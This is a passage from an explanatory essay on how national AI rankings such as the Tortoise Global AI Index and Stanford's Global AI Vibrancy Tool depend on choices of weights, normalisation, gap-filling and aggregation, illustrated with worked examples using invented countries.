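| A over D | 30 | 30 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| A over B | 10 | 20 | 1/3 | 5/9 |
| C over D | 3.3 | 40 | 1/13 | 5/13 |

B overtakes A once use has more than 5/9 of the weight. D overtakes C once use has more than 5/13, or about 38%. That is only slightly above the 33% it has in the plain average, so D's last place there means very little.

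A smaller change in the weights can reverse a larger lead. A leads D by 30 points and B leads D by only 20, but B's lead survives a larger change in the weights because D's advantage over B on use is smaller than its advantage over A.

r is a distance from the starting weights, not the probability that a ranking is right, so it depends on which weights the analyst starts from. If the analyst begins with half the weight on use and a quarter on each of the others, A's lead over B shrinks to 2.5 points and r falls from 1/3 to 1/9. D now leads C, with an r of 1/5. An index maker who publishes r should also be able to justify the starting weights.

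### What happened to the Human Development Index

Foster and colleagues also calculated r for the Human Development Index. The fully robust pairs are the ones that dominance ranks. They make up about 70% of all pairs, but only four of them are within the top ten.

A less demanding test requires an r of at least 25%. With three equal weights, a pair that passes keeps its order as long as each dimension has at least a quarter of the total weight. About 92% of all pairs pass, but only 20 of the 45 pairs in the top ten do. Switzerland ranked ninth and the Netherlands tenth, with an r of 0.6%, so raising a single weight from 33.3% to about 33.7% is enough to swap them. The United States ranked eighth, and its lead over Switzerland had an r of 1.9%.

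The published scores did not show which rankings would hold if the weights changed. Australia led Sweden by 0.006, and Ireland led Canada by the same margin. Australia's lead holds under every weighting because Australia is ahead of Sweden on all three dimensions. Ireland's lead has an r of 14.3%, since Canada does better on health.

A country's progress can be just as sensitive to weights as its rank. Suppose country B moves from (70, 50, 80) to (73, 53, 77). Its plain average rises by one point, but its score falls if use gets more than half the weight. Seth and McGillivray (2016), in *Composite Indices, Alternative Weights, and Comparison Robustness*, tested countries' gains on the Human Development Index between 1980 and 2013 and found that more than two-thirds of the improvements did not hold across their set of alternative weights. A claim that a country has been "catching up" on an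 AI index needs the same check, separately from any claim about its current rank.

### Random weights for the Tortoise index

The Global AI Index, published by the British news company Tortoise Media, is the AI ranking whose weights researchers have tested in most detail. Its 2023 edition covered 62 countries and combined 111 indicators into seven criteria. The weights below are Tortoise's, and the descriptions follow its guide to the ranking, Cesareo and White's *The Global AI Index*.

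| Criterion | What it covers | Weight | Squared correlation with the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | researchers, publications, citations | 0.26 | 0.92 |
| Commercial | start-ups, investment, business projects | 0.24 | 0.83 |
| Talent | skilled AI practitioners | 0.15 | 0.65 |
| Development | platforms and algorithms that AI projects build on | 0.14 | 0.81 |
| Infrastructure | electricity, internet, supercomputers | 0.11 | 0.49 |
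| Operating environment | regulation and public opinion | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| Government strategy | state spending commitments and national plans | 0.04 | 0.22 |

The last column is a rough calculation from Tortoise's weights and the correlations between criteria that Campello, Pelegrina and colleagues (2024) worked out from Tortoise's data in *Mitigating subjectivity and bias in AI development indices*. It assumes that all seven criteria vary equally widely. On that assumption, development has almost as much influence as commercial activity, despite having little more than half its weight, because countries strong in research and business tend to be strong in development too. Development has a correlation of 0.85 with research and 0.83 with commercial activity.

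Tortoise based its weights mostly on data quality, lowering them where figures were patchy and it had to fill in missing values. This is a sensible way to limit the damage from bad numbers, but it treats factors that are hard to measure as if they were unimportant. Research has a weight of 0.26 and government strategy 0.04, so one point on research offsets 6.5 points on government strategy. A reader who thinks state support is decisive will not accept that rate just because the data on state support are thin.

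Campello and colleagues replaced the fixed weights with random ones. They drew a weight between 0 and 1 for each criterion, ranked all 62 countries with those weights, and repeated this many times. They combined the results into a single list by putting one country above another if it ranked higher in more than half the draws.

| Place | Tortoise 2023 | Random weights | Random weights in Tortoise's order of importance |
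|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | United States | United States | United States |
| 2 | China | China | China |
| 3 | Singapore | Singapore | Singapore |
| 4 | United Kingdom | South Korea | United Kingdom |
| 5 | Canada | Germany | Israel |
| 6 | South Korea | Canada | Switzerland |
| 7 | Israel | United Kingdom | Canada |
| 8 | Germany | Finland | Germany |
| 9 | Switzerland | Japan | South Korea |
| 10 | Finland | Netherlands | Netherlands |

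The United Kingdom falls from fourth to seventh because random weights count its weak criteria more. Government Transformation's *UK ranks fourth in Global AI index* reports that the UK came fifth on talent, research and commercial activity, but 24th on infrastructure and 40th on operating environment. Tortoise gives the three strong criteria 65% of the weight and the two weak ones 17%. When all seven weights are random, each criterion averages a seventh of the total, so the strong three drop to 43% and the weak two rise to 29%.

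So random weights lean towards equal weights, which is itself a view about what matters, and one that Tortoise deliberately rejected. For the last column of the table, Campello and colleagues kept Tortoise's order of importance, with research first and government strategy last, and varied only the sizes of the weights. Britain went back to fourth, and South Korea, which was fourth with fully random weights, came ninth.

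Very small changes in weights can reorder countries with similar scores. When Campello and colleagues raised the weight on infrastructure from 0.11 to 0.12 and lowered the weight on operating environment from 0.06 to 0.05, Canada and South Korea swapped fifth and sixth place. If criteria run from 0 to 100, this shift can change the gap between two countries' weighted sums by at most two points, so the two countries must have been within two points of each other beforehand.

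Scores below the top two were just as close together in the 2024 edition. loveMONEY's *The world's AI superpowers, ranked* lists Singapore with 32 points, the UK with 30, France with 28, South Korea and Germany with 27 each, Canada and Israel with 26 each, and India with 24. A country's rise from sixth to fourth on such a list may reflect only a small change to the formula.

Campello and colleagues also tried to correct for overlap between the criteria using the Choquet integral, a variant of the weighted sum that gives a country less credit for scoring well on two correlated criteria than on two unrelated ones. In their preferred version, with Tortoise's weights, Canada and South Korea again changed places, as did Israel and Germany. The other top ten countries kept their positions. They argue that research should count for less because it overlaps so much with other criteria, but a high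 correlation is weak evidence of double counting. Rich countries tend to be healthy too, yet hardly anyone would give health less credit in a development index for that reason.

### Does the United States dominate China?

The United States ranked first and China second in every version of the ranking, with fixed or random weights and with or without the correction for overlap. Campello and colleagues conclude that the two countries' positions do not depend on the weights. Their lists cannot fully establish this, because each one shows only which country won most of the draws.

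If every combination of the three weights is equally likely, invented country C beats D in about 62% of them and A beats B in 80%. A list built from majorities would rank C above D just as it ranks A above B, although D wins more than a third of the time. To show that the weights cannot matter, one has to look at the criteria themselves.

In 2023 the United States did not lead China on every measure. According to Government Transformation, China came third on government strategy and the US eighth, so a weighting with enough emphasis on strategy would put China ahead. Tortoise gave strategy only 4% of the weight, so the US may have won because an area where it was weak counted for little.

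The size of the American lead makes that unlikely. The US total was 100 and China's was 62, a margin of 38. The contrary gap can be at most 100, the length of the scale, so r is at least 38 / 138, or about 0.28. (The figure may be a little lower if Tortoise rescaled the totals to give the leader exactly 100.) Even in this worst case, the weight on government strategy would have to rise from 4% to about 30% before China overtook the US. China's second place also looks secure. The Stack reported that China's weakness was implementation, the group made up of talent, infrastructure and operating environment. Random weights raise that group's share from 32% to 43% on average, and China still came second.

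Tortoise also groups its seven criteria into three pillars, and Techzine (2023) reported that the US came first on all three. On the pillars, then, the US dominates China. Government strategy shares a pillar with commercial activity, which has six times its weight, so the US wins that pillar easily despite its poor result on strategy. The same data can therefore show dominance or not, depending on how far the analyst has combined the criteria.

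By the 2024 edition, the US appears to outscore China on all seven criteria. Raconteur's *The race for AI supremacy* reports that the US came first or second on each one. Italy came first on operating environment and Saudi Arabia on government strategy, so the US was second on both, ahead of China. India came second on talent, so the US was first. China came second on four criteria, which must be the remaining four, so the US was first on those too. Unless there were ties, no choice of weights on these seven scores would put China ahead.

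That is a strong result about Tortoise's index, but it shows less about AI itself because it takes the index's seven criteria and their scores as given. The scores for government strategy in particular rest on judgement, and the US moved from eighth to second on that criterion in a single edition.

### Four ways to choose the weights

Index makers have four main ways to choose weights, and they can lead to quite different rankings. The table applies them to the four invented countries, using two imaginary expert panels to show how much the results depend on who is on the panel.

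| Method | Weights on models, computing power, use | Order |
|---|---|---|
| Experts who care about building AI | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | A, B, C, D |
| Experts who care about using AI | 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | B, A, D, C |
| Equal weights | 1/3 each | A, B, C, D |
| Statistical weights | in the ratio 1, 1, −0.5 (roughly) | A, B, C, D |
| Most favourable weights | different for each country | A, B and D tied, then C |

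An advantage of expert weights is that somebody is answerable for them. Stanford's *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (2024) uses a panel's weights by default and lets users change them. The weakness of expert weights, which Paruolo and colleagues identified, is that experts allocate tokens by importance, but the formula uses the tokens as exchange rates between dimensions. It would be better to ask the panel how many points on one dimension they would trade for a point on another.

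Even equal weights depend on how the analyst divides up the subject. Suppose someone splits computing power into two columns, chips and data centres, and gives each country its old computing power score in both. The countries haven't changed, but computing power now has half the total weight, and A's lead over B grows from 10 points to 15.

Statistical weights usually come from *principal component analysis* (PCA), which finds the combination of indicators along which countries differ most. For the four countries, this combination gives use a negative weight, so each extra point of use lowers a country's score by about half a point. No index maker would publish that, and correcting it by hand requires a judgement, because PCA weights reflect patterns in the data, not what is worth having. Paruolo and colleagues note that the makers of the Product Market Regulation Index dropped PCA weights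 in favour of a simpler method that was easier to explain.

The fourth method, *benefit of the doubt*, gives each country the weights that maximize its total as a percentage of the top country's total under the same weights. That percentage is the country's score. A scores 100% with all the weight on models, and D does with all the weight on use. B also scores 100%, for example with 40% on models and 60% on use, where it has 76 points to A's 72 and D's 66. C does best with half the weight on each, but it has 55 points when A and B have 75, so it scores 73%.

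Scoring each country with the weights that favor it most is attractive because no government can then complain about the weights. *Rank-optimal weighting* (2016) applies a related idea to the Better Life Index, a comparison of living conditions by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. It finds the weights that give each country its highest possible rank.

The benefit-of-the-doubt method is close to useless for settling who leads, because any country that is best at something can tie for first. In Tortoise's 2024 index, Italy scored 100 on operating environment and 2 on development, and Saudi Arabia scored 100 on government strategy and 4 on talent. With no limits on the weights, the method would rate both level with the United States. China, which was behind the US in every category, would rank below Italy.

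How much the choice of method matters depends on the data. *Conditions and methods for creating composite indices of sustainable and inclusive wellbeing* (2026), a review, compared 16 alternative methods with the plain average on ten fictitious countries. Thirteen had correlations with the average of between 0.88 and 0.99, while PCA and most-favourable weights had correlations of only 0.55 and 0.56. The countries had deliberately lopsided profiles, which makes the differences larger than for most real data, though real countries' AI profiles are fairly lopsided too.

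### Agreeing on limits instead of weights

People who disagree about exact weights may still agree that some are unreasonable. Seth and McGillivray (2018), in *Composite indices, alternative weights, and comparison robustness*, therefore assume a consensus on the smallest and largest weight each dimension may have, then check which rankings hold for all weights within those limits.

The allowed weightings form a region with straight edges, and the difference between two countries' totals is always largest and smallest at the region's corners. Foster and colleagues show that an analyst therefore needs to compare the countries only at those corners to check whether their ranking holds under every allowed weighting.

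Suppose everyone accepts that models, computing power and use should each get between 20% and 50% of the weight. The corners are the six ways of assigning 50%, 30% and 20% to the three dimensions. A beats B at all six, most narrowly by 73 points to 71 when use gets 50%, models 30% and computing power 20%. A and B both beat C and D at every corner.

These limits leave a lot of room for disagreement, but they raise the number of ranked pairs from two to five out of six. Only C and D remain unranked, since C leads when use has 20% of the weight and D leads when it has 50%. If the parties also agreed to cap the weight on use at a third, C would lead D and all four countries would be ranked.

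## Rescaling, country size and trade-offs between strengths

Even when people agree on weights, they cannot rank countries until someone converts dollars, patents and download speeds into scores on a common scale, decides whether to divide by population, and picks a rule for combining the results. Each of these choices can reverse a ranking while the weights stay fixed. Stanford HAI's Global AI Vibrancy Tool, an online index of 36 countries, is a useful example because its makers have published the formulas.

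### How the Vibrancy Tool calculates a score

The Stanford researchers who made the Global AI Vibrancy Tool were once reluctant to rank countries. Roger Swannell's web note of the same name reproduces what seems to be the tool's original description, in which its makers call single rankings "notoriously tricky". The 2024 version has a single ranking that combines 42 indicators, grouped into eight pillars.

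| Pillar | Indicators | Share of total weight | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 13 | 28.6% | publications, patents, notable models |
| Economy | 10 | 22.9% | private investment, hiring |
| Infrastructure | 4 | 17.1% | supercomputers, internet speed |
| Policy and governance | 3 | 11.4% | national strategy, laws passed |
| Responsible AI | 6 | 5.7% | papers submitted to conferences |
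| Education | 2 | 5.7% | degree programmes in English |
| Public opinion | 3 | 5.7% | social media posts |
| Diversity | 1 | 2.9% | gender balance of AI workers |

The tool first puts every indicator on a common range, a step known as *normalisation*. It uses the *min-max* method, which gives the lowest country 0, the highest 100, and any other country

100 × (its value − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value).

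It then takes a weighted average of the indicators in each pillar, and a weighted average of the pillars.

Four senior members of the team each proposed weights from 0 to 10, and the tool uses the median. They gave low weights to pillars with patchy data, such as education, and set the weight to zero for three indicators that covered fewer than 40% of the countries.

An indicator's share of the total score is its weight within its pillar multiplied by the pillar's weight. Oddly, a country gains more from publishing a national AI strategy, which is scored yes or no (4.4 points out of 100), than from leading the world in notable models (3.7) or private investment (3.6).

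Users can change these weights with sliders, but they cannot add indicators or change the normalisation, the treatment of gaps in the data or the use of averages. For example, users who think business use of AI matters most cannot give it any weight. The team considered including the share of businesses that use AI but left it out because surveys cover too few countries.

### Filling gaps in the data

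When a country has no figure for an indicator, the tool uses the median of the countries that have one. When no country has a figure, the tool drops the indicator and divides its weight among the other indicators.

This second rule noticeably affected the ranking in 2023, when figures for semiconductor exports were unavailable. If their weight stayed within the infrastructure pillar, as the formula implies, internet speed rose from 3.7% of the total to 5.1% and then counted for more than notable models. The ranking also lost its only indicator of trade in chips, although that was a poor indicator for AI because it included parts such as diodes and transistors.

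The median is a reasonable guess when a country has a value that nobody has measured, but not when the gap means zero. In 2019 only about two of the 36 countries had a recorded foundation model (a large general-purpose model on which developers build other products). The median of two numbers lies halfway between them, so if the tool followed its rule literally, the 34 countries with no recorded model each scored 50 on that indicator, while the country with the second-highest count scored 0.

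By 2023, 15 countries had a count, so up to seven of them could still have scored below the 21 without one. The same probably happens with supercomputers. The data come from a list of the world's 500 fastest machines, so a country missing from the list has no machine that qualifies.

In 2023, China had data for 35 of the 42 indicators and the United States for 41. Apart from chip exports, China's gaps are probably the five indicators that rely on LinkedIn profiles and one that counts online job advertisements, which has no weight. The five LinkedIn indicators make up about 10.5% of the total weight, so correct figures for them could move China's score by about ten points at most. China was 30 points behind the United States and 13 ahead of Britain, so guesses about missing data did not decide the top three places. They may well have affected the order further down, where only about nine points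 separated third from tenth.

### How a newcomer can reverse two other countries

Min-max scores depend on which countries are in the sample. The following example uses four invented countries, P, Q, R and S (unrelated to the P, Q and R of the earlier cycle), with raw values for computing power and use of AI, weighted equally.

| Country | Computing power | Use | Score without S | Score with S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
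| P | 10 | 60 | 66.7 | 55 |
| Q | 30 | 50 | 75 | 40 |
| R | 0 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| S | 100 | 45 | – | 62.5 |

Without S, computing power runs from 0 to 30 and use from 40 to 60. P scores 33.3 on computing power and 100 on use, an average of 66.7. Q scores 100 and 50, an average of 75. Adding S, which has far more computing power than any other country, lowers P's score for computing power to 10 and Q's to 30. The scores for use don't change, because S's use lies between the existing extremes. P now leads Q by 55 to 40, although neither country has changed.

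Adding S raises the value of one unit of use from 1.5 units of computing power to 5. Q has 20 more units of computing power than P but 10 fewer units of use, so Q leads only when a unit of use is worth less than 2 units of computing power. Adding S therefore puts P ahead, as would adding any country with more than 40 units of computing power and between 40 and 60 units of use.

Adding a country to the comparison cannot reverse a ranking by dominance, because min-max scores keep the countries in the same order on every dimension. P and Q both stay ahead of R. Only pairs in which neither country dominates the other, such as the United States and China, can switch places.

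The choice of which countries to include therefore partly determines how much a gain on one indicator offsets a loss on another. Stanford's team required countries to have data for 70% of the indicators, but admitted Estonia, Malaysia, Mexico, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Turkey below that level because of their strategic importance. When one of these six has the highest or lowest value on an indicator, it affects the scores of all the other countries in the sample.

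In the extreme case of an index with only two countries, the leader on each indicator scores 100 and the other scores 0, whether the lead is tiny or enormous. A country's total is therefore the combined weight of the indicators on which it leads. If the index covered only P and Q, they would tie at 50.

*Quantifying the AI Gap* (Li and Yin, 2025) scores the United States at 68.1 and China at 59.4. It rescales each indicator between fixed high and low values, such as international benchmarks or policy goals, so that new data do not change the old scores.

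Someone still has to choose the fixed limits, and the choice can change which country leads. If both dimensions run from 0 to 100, Q leads P by 40 to 35. If use runs from 40 to 60 instead, P leads Q by 55 to 40. Q's supporters can at least see which limits they are disputing, and adding another country to the ranking does not change those limits.

Some index makers also use logarithmic scales. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) scores countries on the logarithm of their number of notable models, with a top score of 10 at 663 models, because a few countries have so many more than the rest. On this scale 35 models score 5.5 points, but on a linear scale they would score about 0.5. Every doubling adds the same amount, so going from one model to two counts for as much as going from 300 to 600. That may suit a comparison of middle powers, where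 the first few models show that a country can build them, but it would be a strange way to measure a country's share of the world's models.

### Why 70 against 40 is not "nearly double"

The tool gave the United States 70.06 points for 2023 and China 40.17. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool*, the paper that explains the method, describes the American score as "nearly double" the Chinese one. That overstates the ratio, which is 1.74. More importantly, ratios of min-max scores have no meaning.

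Suppose the slowest internet in the sample runs at 50 megabits per second and the fastest at 250, and speeds are rescaled from 0 to 100. A country with 190 megabits scores 70 and a country with 130 scores 40. The first country's score is 75% higher, but its connection is only 46% faster. If the slowest country had 100 megabits instead of 50, the same two countries would score 60 and 20, a ratio of three to one.

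A min-max score of 0 means "lowest in this sample", not "none". Zero degrees Celsius likewise doesn't mean "no heat", so 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. Some of the tool's indicators, such as notable models, have a lowest value at or near zero, so rescaling roughly preserves their ratios. But the tool averages them with internet speeds and the mood of social media posts, so the ratio of two countries' total scores doesn't measure anything. In the underlying data, the United States had 8.7 times China's private investment and four times as many notable models, while China received nearly three times as many AI patents.

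The same caution applies to the 2.7% gap between the best American and Chinese models in March 2026. That figure comes from ratings of 1,503 and 1,464 in Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026). The zero point of such ratings is arbitrary, so adding 1,000 to every rating would shrink the gap to 1.6% without changing the difference in points between any two models.

Within one sample and one year, differences between min-max scores are more meaningful. A gap of 30 points out of 100 is large relative to the spread among countries, wherever the zero point is set.

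### Comparing scores from different years

Stanford's team presents the tool as a way to follow scores over time, and calculates the index separately for each calendar year. If the team also takes the highest and lowest values from each year separately, as this implies, a country can improve and still lose points.

American private investment in AI rose from $67.2 billion in 2023 to $285.9 billion in 2025, and Chinese investment rose from $7.8 billion to $12.4 billion. If this indicator were rescaled so that the leading country scored 100 and the lowest, with investment near zero, scored 0, China's score would fall from about 11.5 to 4.3 even though its investment grew by 60%. America's score would be 100 in both years even though its investment more than quadrupled. The scores would show that China's investment fell further behind America's, but not whether either country's investment grew.

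The list of indicators also changed. Sixteen of the 42 have no data for any country in 2017, including all those for responsible AI and public opinion. The tool shows the United States overtaking China in 2018 and widening its lead by 2023. Stanford HAI's *Global AI Power Rankings* (2024), which announced the results, describes the US as "quickly pulling away". The raw figures for investment and notable models support that description for those two indicators. The index is weaker evidence because it used at most 26 indicators at the start of the period and 41 at the end, so some of the change may come from the added indicators. The team advises caution about years with different data coverage.

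Different editions of the tool are harder still to compare.

| Version | Year of data | Indicators | United States | China | Third place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version of the 2024 paper | 2023 | 42 | 70.78 | 36.41 | Britain, 31.89 |
| November 2024 paper | 2023 | 42 | 70.06 | 40.17 | Britain, 27.21 |
| 2025 edition | 2024 | 23 | 78.60 | 36.95 | India, 21.59 |

The first row comes from *Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (2024). China's lead over Britain grew from 4.5 points in that version to 13 in the November paper, though both used the same year of data and the same number of indicators. The November paper adds that it gave lower weights to pillars with limited international data. This probably explains much of the shift, since education is one of those pillars and Britain is strong in it.

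*The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2025) extends the data to 2024 and streamlines the list of indicators. The scores for that edition come from AIgazine's *US tops 2025 AI rankings*, which refers to a "growing gap" between the US and China. The gap in the table grows from 30 points to 42, but it is unclear how much of the increase is due to changes in the two countries and how much to changes in the formula.

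India's position raises the same doubt. AI Spectrum India's *India ranks third in Global AI Vibrancy Index* reports that India rose from seventh place to third, but the November 2024 paper had India fourth. The most likely explanation is that Stanford's team recalculated the earlier year with the new indicators.

### Totals and rates

The tool can also show results per head of population, which changes the leader for 2023. Luxembourg comes first with 46.84, followed by Singapore with 43.72 and the United States with 27.29.

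Totals are the right measure for questions about what a country can do in the world. Training a frontier model takes as much computing power in a country of six million people as in one of a billion, and Luxembourg's high rate of AI activity per person does not help it reach that amount. Totals also suit questions about market share, military power or influence over technical standards.

Rates are the right measure of how far AI has reached a country's people. A government that wants to know whether its schools or firms are falling behind learns little from a total, which mostly reflects population size. Rates also make a fairer test of policy, because governments aren't responsible for the size of their countries.

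Converting totals to per-person rates would change the earlier table of nine indicators for the United States and China. China has about four times America's population but leads on citations by only about 1.6 to one, so the United States is well ahead per person. The United States would also lead on patents per person if China's lead in total patents is still about three to one, as it was in 2023. China would keep its lead on industrial robots, where it is ahead by nearly nine to one, and on manufacturers' use of AI, which is already a rate. The United States would then lead on seven of the nine indicators instead of five. Per-person rates are a poor measure of scientific influence, though, because researchers abroad build on the total stock of Chinese work, not the amount per Chinese citizen.

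Per-person rates for small countries are also unstable. Singapore, with about six million people, released one notable model in 2025, roughly as many per person as the United States released with 59. With two models it would have had nearly twice the American rate, and with none it would have tied for last. The Stanford team plans to average scores over three or five years, which should reduce such jumps.

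Some quantities make no sense per person. A law applies to everyone in the country, so a law in Luxembourg should not count about 500 times as much as an American one just because Luxembourg has fewer people. Yet policy and governance is one of the pillars behind Luxembourg's first place.

The tool's standard view also mixes totals with rates. In its sub-index of economic competitiveness, Luxembourg scored 26.25 for 2023, just behind China's 27.09. Rates, such as the share of workers with AI skills, make up a third of the sub-index's weight, and Luxembourg was in the world's top three on several of them. China's figures for these rates were probably the medians filled in for missing data. The near tie therefore doesn't show which country leads on totals or on rates.

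### Averages, geometric means and minimums

The analyst must then combine the scores. The weighted sum lets any strength make up for any weakness at a constant rate. A *geometric mean* multiplies the scores and takes a root, the cube root if there are three. The *minimum* is the lowest score.

Suppose a country F, with the profile (100, 10, 100) for models, computing power and use, joins the four invented countries. It has the best models and the heaviest use but almost no computing power of its own.

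| Country | Profile | Average | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (90, 80, 60) | 76.7 | 75.6 | 60 |
| B | (70, 50, 80) | 66.7 | 65.4 | 50 |
| C | (60, 40, 50) | 50 | 49.3 | 40 |
| D | (30, 20, 90) | 46.7 | 37.8 | 20 |
| F | (100, 10, 100) | 70 | 46.4 | 10 |

F is second by average, fourth by geometric mean and last by minimum. The other four keep the same order on all three measures. C and D are almost level by average but much further apart on the other two measures because D's profile is so uneven.

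All three formulas belong to one family, the *generalised mean*. With equal weights, it raises each score to the power p, averages the results, and raises that average to the power 1/p. When p is 1, this is the ordinary average. It approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and the minimum as p falls towards minus infinity. *Conditions and methods for creating composite indices of sustainable and inclusive wellbeing* describes p as controlling how far high scores can compensate for low ones, from fully to not at all. B overtakes F once p drops below about 0.8, so F's second place depends on assuming that strengths can replace one another almost perfectly.

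With a geometric mean, the exchange rate depends on the country's scores. If A loses one point of computing power, it needs about 90/80, or 1.1, extra points on models to make up for it. F needs about 100/10, or 10, because its score for computing power is much lower than its score for models.

### Units and zeros

A second advantage of the geometric mean is that its rankings do not depend on units. If an analyst switches to a unit of computing power a thousand times smaller, every country's computing figure becomes a thousand times larger. With three dimensions, every geometric mean then becomes ten times larger, so the order stays the same. An arithmetic mean can change the order, because only the computing term of the sum grows.

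Ebert and Welsch (2003) illustrate this in *Indikatoren der Umweltqualität* with two polluted bodies of water. The first has 0.08 milligrams of phosphorus and 0.12 grams of suspended matter per litre, and the second has 0.14 milligrams and 0.09 grams. Adding the figures gives 0.20 for the first and 0.23 for the second, so the second ranks as more polluted. With both substances in milligrams, the sums are 120.08 and 90.14, and the first ranks as more polluted. Multiplying the figures ranks the second as more polluted in both cases. *Meaningful environmental indices* (Ebert and Welsch, 2004) treats the general problem.

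The advantage holds only for quantities with a true zero, such as weights, dollars or numbers of chips. Temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit have no true zero. If the average of two temperatures rises when both are measured in Celsius, it also rises when both are measured in Fahrenheit, but their product may rise in one scale and fall in the other. The Vibrancy Tool mixes the two kinds of quantity, since it includes a measure of sentiment that runs from −100 to +100.

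When data have true zeros, a geometric mean can use the raw figures instead of min-max scores. P then scores 24.5 and Q scores 38.7. Adding S, which scores 67.1, changes neither score.

R, however, gets 0 because it has no computing power, and one zero makes the whole product zero. Min-max scaling makes this problem much worse because it always gives the lowest country on each indicator a 0. Only seven of the tool's 36 countries had a notable model in the 2025 counts, so a geometric mean across all the indicators would leave the other 29 tied at zero.

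A common fix is to replace zeros with a tiny number. *The Token Efficiency Index* (2026), which compares how efficiently organisations use AI models, uses one billionth on a scale from 0 to 1. This barely changes other organisations' scores, but it largely determines the score of any organisation that had a zero. With three measures, an organisation that scores 1, 1 and 0 gets 0.001 overall, but it would get 0.1 if the replacement were one thousandth. An organisation with 0.05 on all three measures would rank above it in the first case and below it in the second.

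A better solution is to set the bottom of the scale well below any likely value. In the Human Development Index, for example, the floor for life expectancy is 20 years.

### The Human Development Index changes its formula

In 2010 the United Nations Development Programme replaced the arithmetic mean in the Human Development Index with a geometric mean, so that high income could not fully make up for poor health or schooling. Paruolo and colleagues recalculated the 2010 index with an arithmetic mean and found that health, education and income had a similar influence on the result under either formula. They still thought the idea behind the change had merit.

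In *Troubling Tradeoffs in the Human Development Index* (2010), the economist Martin Ravallion objected to the trade-offs that the new formula implied. He argued that it had greatly reduced the weight on long life in poor countries, probably without most users noticing.

The formula shows why. Income enters the 2010 index as a logarithm, measured from a floor of $163 a year. With a geometric mean, one more year of life expectancy is worth as much as an extra annual income of about

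y × ln(y / 163) / (L − 20),

where y is income per person, L is life expectancy and ln is the natural logarithm. For a country with $500 and a life expectancy of 50, this comes to $19. For a country with $40,000 and a life expectancy of 80, it is about $3,700. The old formula put the value at roughly a tenth of annual income, or $50 and $4,000. The change cut the value of a year of life by more than half in the poor country and by less than a tenth in the rich one.

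Income is the poor country's weakest score, so raising it has a very large effect on the geometric mean. If life expectancy there fell from 50 to 49, income growth of about 4% would keep the index from falling.

Any single number that combines health and income implies a price on life, even if, as defenders of the index can argue, the index was never meant to set one. Users who rank countries by that number accept the price. Ravallion held that another formula could limit substitution without such extreme rates, and he did not want to go back to the average.

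An AI index that used a geometric mean would have the same feature. Country D, with 20 points for computing power and 90 for use, could gain one point for computing power, lose four for use and still get a higher overall score. Whether that trade-off is sensible depends on what the extra computing power would do for D.

### When a strength can make up for a shortage of chips

Under Liebig's law of the minimum, a rule from agronomy, the nutrient in shortest supply determines a crop's growth. Extra nitrogen does nothing for a plant that lacks phosphorus. If chips limited AI in the same way, the minimum would be the right formula and F would deserve to rank last.

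The evidence on China does not fit such a strict rule. Its chip production is about 4% of Nvidia's, yet its best models are rated close to the best American ones. But Chinese firms also get some access to American computing power through renting, smuggling and distillation, so this doesn't prove that other strengths have replaced chips.

More efficient software is the clearest substitute for chips. *《全球人工智能创新指数报告2026》发布* (Liu, 2026), a Chinese news report on a state institute's index, gives the institute's estimate that leading Chinese models are on average 30.4% more efficient than American ones, measured as an intelligence score divided by the computing power used in training. Taken at face value, this would make 40 units of chips do the work of 52, and four units the work of about five. The gain is proportional to the number of chips a country has, which is a reason to multiply chips and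 efficiency instead of adding them.

The estimate is probably too favorable to China. If doubling the computing power raises a model's score from 50 to 55, the ratio of score to computing power falls by almost half. So smaller training runs look more efficient on this measure even when the engineers are no better.

Electricity is a more limited substitute. A country with spare power can run a larger number of older, less energy-efficient chips, but only if it has those chips. The institute reports that data centres account for about 0.72% of China's generating capacity, a lower share than in the US, and that the grid has room for more.

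How replaceable chips are also depends on the time allowed. A country with money and engineers can do little within a year about a shortage caused by export controls, but over ten years it may be able to build chip factories. Averaging a country's strengths is therefore easier to defend when forecasting its long-run strength than when comparing the models two countries could train next spring.

An index can allow substitution in some places and limit it in others. The European Skills Index takes ordinary averages within each dimension and a geometric mean across them, according to JRC's *Step 6* (2019), a set of training slides from the European Commission's research centre. An AI index built this way would let patents make up for publications, since both are signs of research, but would limit how far either could make up for chips. The Vibrancy Tool uses ordinary averages at both levels.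 With its 2023 weights, about two extra points on patents offset the loss of one point on supercomputing capacity.

A country can also get around a bottleneck by buying from abroad. Singapore can use generative AI widely because its people have access to models that others built, so its weakness in building models hardly matters in a comparison of use. F could likewise rent computing power, and while it can, its score of 10 for domestic chips is a poor guide to what it can do. If its suppliers cut it off, the chip shortage would start to limit F, and its lowest score would become a better guide to its position than its average.

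## How published AI indices rank the same countries

Anyone who publishes an AI index has to make all of these choices, and index makers also measure different things. Some measure how much AI a country builds and pays for, while others measure how well its government and economy are placed to use AI. China ranks second in indices of AI building and spending, but as low as 30th in indices of readiness.

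### What five indices measure

Stanford HAI's Global AI Vibrancy Tool is meant to show how active each country's AI sector is. The 2025 edition has 23 indicators, according to AI Spectrum India. The tool's standard ranking relies mostly on totals.

The Global AI Index, which Tortoise Media now publishes with the British newspaper The Observer, is meant to measure a country's overall AI capability. Taiwan News reports that the 2025 edition covers 93 countries and uses 108 indicators from 24 sources. The index combines totals (scale) with rates (intensity). Comland's *Global AI Index 2025* notes that Singapore stands out for its intensity.

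The Government AI Readiness Index, published by the British consultancy Oxford Insights, measures how well governments can use AI to benefit the public. The 2025 edition (Iida, Rahim and colleagues, 2026) scored 195 countries on 69 indicators in six pillars. Four of the pillars (policy capacity, governance, public-sector adoption and resilience) concern what a government has set up more than how much AI the country produces, so a large population gives little advantage on them.

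The International Monetary Fund's *AI Preparedness Index (AIPI)* rates how prepared 174 economies were in 2023 to adopt AI, rather than to lead in inventing it. Nearly all of its 29 indicators are rates, such as broadband subscriptions per 100 people, or ratings, such as survey answers about graduates' skills. Only one deals directly with AI research.

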